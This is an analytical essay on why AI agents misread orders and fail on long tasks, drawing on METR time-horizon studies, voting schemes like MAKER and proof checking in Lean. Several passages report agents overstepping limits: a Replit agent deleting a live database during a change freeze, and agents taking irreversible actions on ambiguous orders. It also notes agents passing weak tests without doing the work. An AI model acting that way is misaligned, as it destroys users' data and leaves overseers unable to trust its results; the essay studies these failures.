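Abbaschian's taxonomy draws on nine fields, from linguistics to communication engineering, and covers misunderstandings between people and between people and machines. It lists 11 mechanisms. Eight usually create a misunderstanding, two usually make one worse, and the last, a failure to check and correct, determines whether anyone discovers it. If M is the intended meaning and M̂ is the listener's reading, a misunderstanding occurs when

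d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

Here d is the difference between the two, and τ is the point at which that difference would change what the listener does, concludes or commits to, whether or not anyone notices.

Abbaschian also describes how a listener chooses a reading. In simplified form,

P(meaning | words, K) ∝ P(words | meaning, K) × P(meaning | K)

K is what the listener knows. The first term on the right is how well the words fit a possible meaning, and the second is how plausible that meaning was beforehand. At Balaclava "the guns" fitted both sets of guns equally well, so the choice depended on the second term, and Lucan could see only one set. Two copies of a model that have done different work have the same weights but a different K, so they can find different meanings plausible and read the same order differently.

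The taxonomy separates badly expressed intentions from ones that were never settled. Abbaschian's example of the first is the 1977 disaster at Tenerife airport. In fog, a captain radioed that his aircraft was now "at takeoff", meaning that it had begun its run. The controller took this to mean that it was waiting at the takeoff position. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died. Different words would have conveyed what the captain meant.

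In an invented example of the second, a manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager says this isn't what they needed but can't say what is, then asks for a call to the client, and finally for a short summary for a meeting. The manager could not have prevented this by wording the first request differently, because they had not yet decided what they wanted.

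This distinction is useful for anyone who gives orders to agents. If the user has a clear intention, one good question may resolve the ambiguity, but if not, the agent may do better to produce a quick, reversible draft that helps the user decide.

Balaclava is not among Abbaschian's nine cases, but it seems to fit another mechanism on the list, in which a speaker overestimates what the listener knows. Both this fit and, so far, the taxonomy itself are matters of judgement. Abbaschian coded all nine cases alone, and six of them are invented or stylised. Abbaschian calls for independent coders to test whether they would classify the cases the same way.

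It also overstates one difference between people and machines when it describes an AI agent as having "no capacity to notice its own misreading". In the vending machine test, Gemini 2.0 Flash did notice that it had misread a delivery date, but only after hundreds of messages. People in ordinary conversation, by contrast, stop to sort out a problem with speaking, hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes, according to a survey of 12 languages that Abbaschian cites. In another experiment, people did this less often when they knew that the words came from a machine, so the lack of correction may be partly due to the people involved.

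### Do human remedies work on agents?

Describing these failures in human terms can lead a manager to look for the wrong cause. Resting a "tired" agent can't change its context. Giving a "disobedient" agent a firmer order won't have a lasting effect if the next summary leaves the order out. Encouragement might seem right for a "discouraged" agent, but telling search agents to carry on barely helped.

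People also make this mistake with one another. Psychologists call it the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook the situation. People are especially tempted to make it when an agent confesses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount how Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database in July 2025 and then reported that it had done so without permission, during a freeze on changes. The confession alone doesn't show whether the agent could still read the order when it acted, gave it too little weight, or misjudged what its command would do, even though it sounds like a guilty employee's. Each of these problems would need a different fix.

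The comparison with humans is more useful for remedies that change the message than for those that change the worker's mood or physical state. Structured handoffs have the best direct evidence. The repaired handoffs that ended forbidden actions in Sun and colleagues' tests resemble the hospital format because they include instructions for the receiver as well as an account of what has happened.

Structure doesn't always help, though. The agents in Liu's games gained little from listing what they had confirmed and ruled out, even though this is a sensible rule for a human laboratory notebook. Filling in a form can help an agent remember to pass on what it knows, but not to find an explanation it's missing.

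A checklist can work for an agent too, if ordinary software maintains it. For example, the harness restores Chen's list of pinned rules to the model's context after each compaction. In one respect this is more reliable than a paper checklist, which a busy person can forget to look at.

Pilots and soldiers also read orders back to the sender. Abbaschian suggests building this into AI systems, but bases the suggestion on research on people and says it still has to be tested on agents. The closest test so far is probably Du and colleagues' experiment, in which a model recited the relevant evidence before answering. But the recitation helped because it replaced a long text with a short one, and nobody checked it for misunderstandings.

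Repeating an order word for word would not catch most misreadings. Raglan would have agreed if Lucan had sent back "prevent the enemy carrying away the guns", but "attack the battery at the end of the valley" would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, an agent told to delete the old backups should name the folder it has chosen and what is in it. The reply has to go to someone who knows what the order meant, since another copy of the agent with the same context may well approve the same wrong folder. That person also has to read the reply, which is far from certain given that Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission requests.

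## Can engineering remove these failures, or will some remain?

Developers have already removed some of these failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed its work as its context filled, but the next model didn't. Other failures shrink with each generation, which suggests they are defects of early models. But agents do much better at work that software can check than at other work, and some orders leave out information that any agent would need to get them right.

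### How long a task can agents finish?

The best-known record of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each one takes. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It is a measure of task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

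In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes that summer, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that forecast already looked much too low.

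The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

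The growth is better established than any single horizon. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had very few tasks that long at the time. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, also included the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

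Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed the easier range some time ago and have kept improving.

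### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord looked for a simple rule behind these results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant hazard rate explained them fairly well. On this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human working time, however much it has already done. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon H is the agent's half-life, and its chance of finishing a task of length t is

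P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

This is the compounding formula for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. If it were right, engineers would have a single number to improve, the failure rate, and halving it would double the horizon at every level of reliability.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same data. In terms of the half-life, it is

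P(success) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For people k was about 0.37. These are the chances of success that the formula gives, in percent:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
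|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the half-life | 84 | 74 | 66 |
| The half-life | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Four times the half-life | 6 | 20 | 31 |

So agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. A person with the same half-life would still beat them on the long tasks.

A falling hazard can be consistent with self-conditioning, which makes mistakes more likely as a run goes on. METR's data show how often an agent finished tasks of different lengths, not when it went wrong, and tasks differ in how well they suit the agent. If an agent never failed on half of all tasks and failed quickly on the rest, its success rate would drop steeply at first as tasks got longer and then level off at 50%. The fitted curve would show a falling hazard even though the agent never got better during a task.

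There is some evidence of such a mixture. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Many of its failures are on tasks it fails consistently, so running the same model again wouldn't help.

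The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs an agent to succeed nearly every time. For an agent with a half-life of 40 hours, a constant hazard rate predicts 99% success on tasks of up to 35 minutes, while the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts it only up to about two minutes. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain.

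If horizons keep doubling every four months, an agent with a half-life of one working week would need about two years to reach 99% success on week-long tasks if the hazard is constant, and nearly three and a half years on the Weibull curve. In both cases, the failures would be temporary but would persist through several more generations of models.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers don't have to wait for each part to become reliable. Early computers used vacuum tubes that often failed, and in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a dependable machine from such parts. One of his methods makes three copies of each calculation and feeds the results into a "majority organ", which outputs whatever value at least two of its inputs share. The organ can fail too.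 If each input is wrong with probability η and the organ reverses its output with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε at 1%, the error settles at about 1.03% however many stages the machine has. Without voting, errors would build up from stage to stage until the output was little better than a coin toss. If ε reaches one in six, voting can no longer hold the errors down. The error also can't fall below ε, because nothing checks the last organ. Von Neumann got around this by carrying each signal on a bundle of many wires and reading the bundle as a whole.

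In November 2025 Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 discs takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

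MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent. The agent sees the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, then replies with a move and the resulting position. The software throws away replies that are too long or in the wrong format, since those are more likely to be wrong. It keeps asking until one reply has k more votes than any other, then adopts that reply.

If a single reply is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of completing s moves is at least

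P(success) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

This assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with one another. At 99% accuracy per reply, the chance of a perfect solution is almost zero without voting, 34% with a required lead of three votes, and 99% with a lead of four. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a trillion moves would need a lead of seven. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and dated model, with a lead of three, and the finished solution had no mistakes.

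MAKER's short contexts matter as well as its votes, because no agent has a long history to read, earlier mistakes to imitate or a summary to rely on. When Sinha and colleagues combined several outputs from the same model in the running-sum test, this did not match the gains from using a larger model.

MAKER can use such short contexts because choosing a move in the puzzle requires unusually little information. Twenty discs can sit on three pegs in 3^20 arrangements, so 32 bits are enough to record the position, and the history before the previous move is irrelevant. The researchers also knew the rule for the next move, which an ordinary program of a few lines could follow without a language model. METR's example of a long task, by contrast, is debugging a complex system. Each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried, so nobody can divide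 the job into a million small ones beforehand.

The independence assumption is also fragile. If the model usually chose the wrong move in just one of the million positions, more votes would make that mistake more likely, and one wrong move spoils the solution.

### When software can check the work

Mathematical proofs are harder to divide up than the Towers of Hanoi, but if they are written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer can verify every step without relying on voting. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof had 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

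If an agent got 99% of those theorems right and nobody checked them, about 295 of the proofs would be faulty. With a checker, an agent that succeeded on only 30% of its attempts would still prove them all, after an average of 3.3 attempts per theorem. Its mistakes would use up time and computing power but wouldn't get into the result. Lean also checks how the agents divide the problem, because the larger theorem isn't accepted without a valid proof from the smaller ones.

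However, a checker doesn't coordinate the agents. The platform that ended their early confusion coordinated them with a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Martin explains that each statement also had its own file, which kept agents from editing the same text.

In the later run with 1,000 agents, when about 100 agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because the machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving every agent its own virtual machine fixed the problem. The final run used a third as many output tokens as the original project and produced a proof one-seventh as long. But it had an easier start, with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the earlier agents had already proved.

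The original project also had an existing proof to follow. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was working on his own formal proof, notes that Claude's version follows a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument. The agents still had to fill in an enormous number of details, but they didn't have to discover why the theorem is true.

Proofs also suit teams of agents, because one agent can ask another to prove a lemma, which is about as well defined as a request can be. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, and struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

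Most checkers are weaker than Lean. Software developers rely on tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. A set of tests is effectively an order written in code, and it can leave things out like an order in English. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems, came from weak tests or from answers that had leaked into training data. METR's staff read through suspicious runs by hand, looking for agents that earned a passing score without doing the task.

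### When nothing can check it

Agents do noticeably worse when no program can decide whether the work is good. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

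The gap may be large in ordinary office work too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this difference may arise because METR's human testers are new to the task and so probably take longer than professionals who already know the project. Naam's estimates for these models also come from a general index of AI ability rather than METR's own tests. Still, only a very large error could fully explain a factor of 33.

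These results fit two predictions. The first is that judgement will keep improving but lag behind coding and mathematics. Developers improve those skills through reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell success from failure, and this is harder to provide when success is vague or takes months to appear. METR's finding of similar exponential trends in other domains, though with different horizons, supports this prediction. The second is that progress will slow as developers run out of things they can score. Chen and colleagues also worry that if developers train and evaluate agents with the same signals, training and evaluation could both miss the same failures, and the scores would keep rising anyway.

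The evidence suggests that these failures are temporary, because the same models keep getting better at tasks they used to fail. But temporary failures can still do harm, since when no program can check the work, people often have little to go on besides the agent's own account.

### What each failure would take to remove

The failures differ in who would have to fix them. Some need better training, which only a model's developer can usually provide. Others need a better harness, an outside check or a clearer order, which a firm can often arrange for itself:

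| Failure | What has reduced it | What is hardest to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hurrying as the context fills | Training | Little, judging by Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lower accuracy in long contexts | Training; a harness that shortens the context | Choosing the current plan from several old ones |
| Errors that breed errors | Training; fresh contexts; outside checks | Revising flawed work without copying its flaws |
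| Distraction | Training; clearing old tool results | Pages that closely resemble the right one |
| Outdated instructions | A clearer order | Conflicts in which the newer source isn't obvious |
| Sensitivity to wording | Training | Changed results on individual orders |
| Rules lost in summaries | A harness that pins them | Understandings that nobody wrote down |
| Findings lost in handoffs | A harness that passes on the full record | Records too long to read |
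| Guessing at vague orders | A clearer order; questions | Limits that nobody thought to mention |
| Mistakes that every copy makes | Outside checks | Work that nothing outside can check |

The division between model and harness isn't fixed. According to Chen and colleagues, the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. They list as an open question how much of an agent's ability comes from each. Training can also make part of a harness unnecessary, as it did with the resets Anthropic built for Sonnet 4.5. A firm that finds a workaround for one model should test whether the next model still needs it.

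The remedies can also conflict. Clearing the context removes distractions and old mistakes, but it can also remove a rule or the one observation that would have explained a fault. Keeping everything preserves the useful information along with the distractions and mistakes. A pinned rule survives every summary, but it becomes outdated when the user changes their mind. Asking questions prevents bad guesses, but a manager with a thousand agents can't answer them all. Engineers can find a better balance for each job, and some of these conflicts will ease as models get better at handling long contexts.

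Outside checks help with the widest range of failures because they catch a mistake whatever its cause, but they are also the hardest to extend to new kinds of work. A firm can sometimes create a check by changing the job, for instance by asking for a working program instead of a report. Otherwise, a person has to read the result, and the amount of reading grows with the number of agents.

### Limits for any agent

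One way to tell a defect of today's models from a more permanent limit is to ask whether a perfect reasoner, given exactly the same text, would also fail. A perfect reasoner wouldn't subtract the small kiwis, copy an earlier mistake, miss a clearly stated rule because it came 100 pages ago, or treat "novel" and "book" as unrelated. These failures are defects, and there is no known reason why training couldn't remove them.

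An incomplete order would still cause trouble. If two intentions fit the order and everything else the agent knows, the agent has to act the same way in both cases, apart from chance. Without further information, the best success rate that any agent can achieve is

P_max = the largest value of P(intention | order, K)

Suppose that, given everything the agent knows, 70% of managers who say "deal with the old backups" want them deleted and the rest want them compressed. An agent that can only guess will be right at most 70% of the time, however intelligent it is. To do better, it has to ask or find information that makes one meaning more likely, such as a record of what this manager wanted last month. Asking won't help if the manager hasn't decided yet.

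This limit explains only part of what the tests measured. In UnderspecBench, agents could have asked which of several candidates "the old one" meant, or left them all alone, but in most cases they acted. A perfect reasoner would have stopped when a mistake could not be undone. The failures involving unstated rules are closer to being permanent. When an order left out a rule, agents never both finished the job and kept to the rule, and a perfect reasoner would often have had no reason to suspect that the rule existed.

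Finite memory also limits any agent. The theorem on summaries applies to every summariser, so a short summary of many unrelated facts must lose some of them. Storage is cheap enough for an agent to keep its whole history on disk, so the practical limit is how much it can reread before each decision. Chen and colleagues point out that task length, context length and the durability of a system's memory are separate things. MAKER completed a very long task in a tiny context because 32 bits held everything that mattered. In an investigation, nobody knows in advance which details will matter, so an agent that can't reread everything will sometimes drop a detail it later needs.

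Some checks also come too late to help. It may take a year to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing, but the agent has to choose on the first day. A better model will choose better, as a good scientist does, but neither can check the choice in advance.

In von Neumann's machine, voting held down the errors from all the earlier parts, but the machine was still no more reliable than its last organ, which nothing checked. In the Fermat project, the final part was a proof checker, and in MAKER it was ordinary code that counted votes. In most office work, the final part is a person who decides whether the result is what they wanted, sometimes by reading a summary that an agent wrote.
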